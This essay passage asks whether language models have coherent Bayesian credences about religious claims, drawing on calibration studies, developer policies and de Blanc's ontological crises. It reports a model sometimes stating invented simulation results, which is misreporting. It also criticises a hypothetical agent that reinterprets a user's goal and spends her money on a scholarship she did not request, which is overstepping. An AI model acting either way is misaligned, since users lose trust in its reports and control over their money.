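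All the models updated too little on the evidence. For the model that came closest to the correct update, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 8 typically multiplied them by about 2.7. One of the prompts used to build the dataset asks for schools of philosophy, which seems to be the closest any of these studies comes to metaphysics. But in this format the result would show which school a speaker is likely to name, not which school is right. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt that token probabilities accurately reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

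Bayesian credences also shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If an agent expects its credence tomorrow to be 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, its credence today should be 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which language models violated this requirement on simple synthetic data. A chatbot would violate it too if its credence that God exists predictably rose during long conversations with believers.

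Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tasks, a model had to choose experiments and update on the results to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 matched the ideal. In a harder version, where no formula gives the exact answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. When given access to Python, it ran the simulation and came close to the ideal.

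These tasks supplied the prior and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. People disagree about both when the hypothesis is that God exists. A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly would still need to get those numbers from somewhere, most likely the human arguments in its training data.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system with Bayesian credences. Potash describes the system, called Scientist AI, as a predictor that learns to give the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language, including explanations that nobody can observe directly. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities. "God exists" is a statement in ordinary language, so such a system could have a credence in it. But the penalty for inconsistency wouldn't determine which coherent credence it had.

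### Stating a probability and acting on it

The betting argument for coherence assumes that credences guide choices. A language model could output a probability of 0.3 and then act as if it were 0.8.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate chat, for a decision about the patient. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to every patient in some group, but the patients it chooses to treat are ill more often than the others. Its decisions then reflect information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in the models they tested, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

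*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can explain a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. It uses 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts ask for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. An agent that maximises its expected points should accept if its credence is above 1/3.

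For the most capable models, the hidden number accurately predicted answers it had not been fitted to. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the hidden number's predictive power. Weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice was reworded, and often needed more confidence to accept it when it was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the models' answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning, so it may be more accurate to attribute a credence to one conversation than to a model as a whole.

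Extending these tests to religion would be difficult. Yamin and colleagues' test requires the right answer for each case, which nobody can supply for questions about God. Smolin and Wilder's method mostly doesn't need right answers, but it does need hundreds of cases. Researchers could use hundreds of supernatural claims, such as claims about ghosts, curses and reincarnation, but they would also need decisions that depend on the model's own credence. If an assistant books a memorial mass because a user asked for one, researchers can't infer from the booking whether the assistant gives any credence to souls.

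### What developers ask models to say

Developers also train models in how to answer questions about religion, so the probability a model states may reflect the developer's policy. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to offer balanced information on contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive ones, and to be calibrated and honest about their confidence. Under the constitution, explaining what a religious teaching means to its followers doesn't count as endorsing it, as long as the context makes the framework clear.

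The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly require models to describe significant viewpoints fairly where people disagree, to be clear about uncertainty, and to avoid confident claims about whether they themselves have subjective experience. The last requirement is the closest the document comes to the question of whether a machine has a soul.

Under policies like these, a model that declines to give a number for God may have no credence, or it may have one that it has learned not to report. An answer of "50%" could come from weighing the evidence or from a habit of sounding neutral. Asking about the same claim indirectly, as Potash did with his newspapers, might help to distinguish these possibilities. If a model answers 50% but its answers about miracles, prayer and religious experience jointly imply 5%, the 50% probably reflects policy. The model would then be no more incoherent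 than a professional who keeps quiet about religion at work.

### Goals that refer to something the system's model lacks

Credences affect actions through goals, and a goal can refer to things that a system's model of the world doesn't contain. De Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's designers define its utility in terms of one model of the world, and the agent then replaces that model with a better one. If the new model doesn't contain the things the goal refers to, the goal no longer determines which outcomes are good.

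Suppose a Catholic user tells an AI agent to spend $500 every November for the good of her mother's soul. She believes that the soul is either at rest or not yet at rest, and that having masses said raises the probability of rest from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent's model contains priests, masses and bank accounts, but no souls. If the agent takes the goal literally, no way of spending the money achieves it, so the agent has no reason to prefer masses to any other purchase.

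De Blanc's proposal is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one, choosing the translation so that actions have matching effects in both. In the user's model, arranging masses leads to rest with probability 0.8. In the agent's model, it leads to a state in which priests have said the masses. The translation should therefore count that state as 0.8 rest and 0.2 no rest, and the state without masses as 0.5 of each. If rest is worth 1 and its absence 0,

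value of having the masses said = 0.8

value of not having them said = 0.5

so the agent pays for the masses. The translation preserves the user's choice without putting a soul in the agent's model. But it can only be as good as the old model. If that model tracked masses only through entries in the parish register, a forged entry would be worth as much as a real mass.

Another approach is to find whatever in the new model is closest to the thing the goal referred to. The agent might decide that the nearest thing to the mother's soul is her memory or her influence on other people, and fund a scholarship in her name. Some people who lose their faith reinterpret their own goals this way. An agent that did it on behalf of a believer would impose its metaphysics on her and spend her money on something she hadn't asked for. Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they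 knew more carries the same risk, because the AI has to decide what counts as knowing more.

The crisis is much milder if the agent gives souls even a small credence. With a credence of 0.01, paying for the masses raises the probability that the mother's soul exists and is at rest by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. A scholarship adds nothing to this goal unless the user believes that it also helps. The agent therefore makes the same choice as someone certain that souls exist. The size of the credence matters only when the agent weighs this goal against others. With a credence of exactly 0, the agent has no basis for choosing, which gives designers a practical reason to prefer regularity.

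An agent acting for someone else can also calculate with that person's credences instead of its own. The user's figures of 0.8 and 0.5 are enough to make the decision, and the agent can ask her if the instruction is unclear. This is easier for a language model than for the agents de Blanc had in mind, because its training data contain a great deal about what Catholics mean by a soul, whatever probability the model would give to souls existing.

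An instruction to do what God wants is harder to translate. The obvious translation replaces what God wants with what the user's church teaches, since the user learns about God's wishes there. This makes it impossible by definition for the church to be mistaken about what God wants, although most believers think their church could be. The agent would also treat any change in the church's teaching as a change in what God wants.
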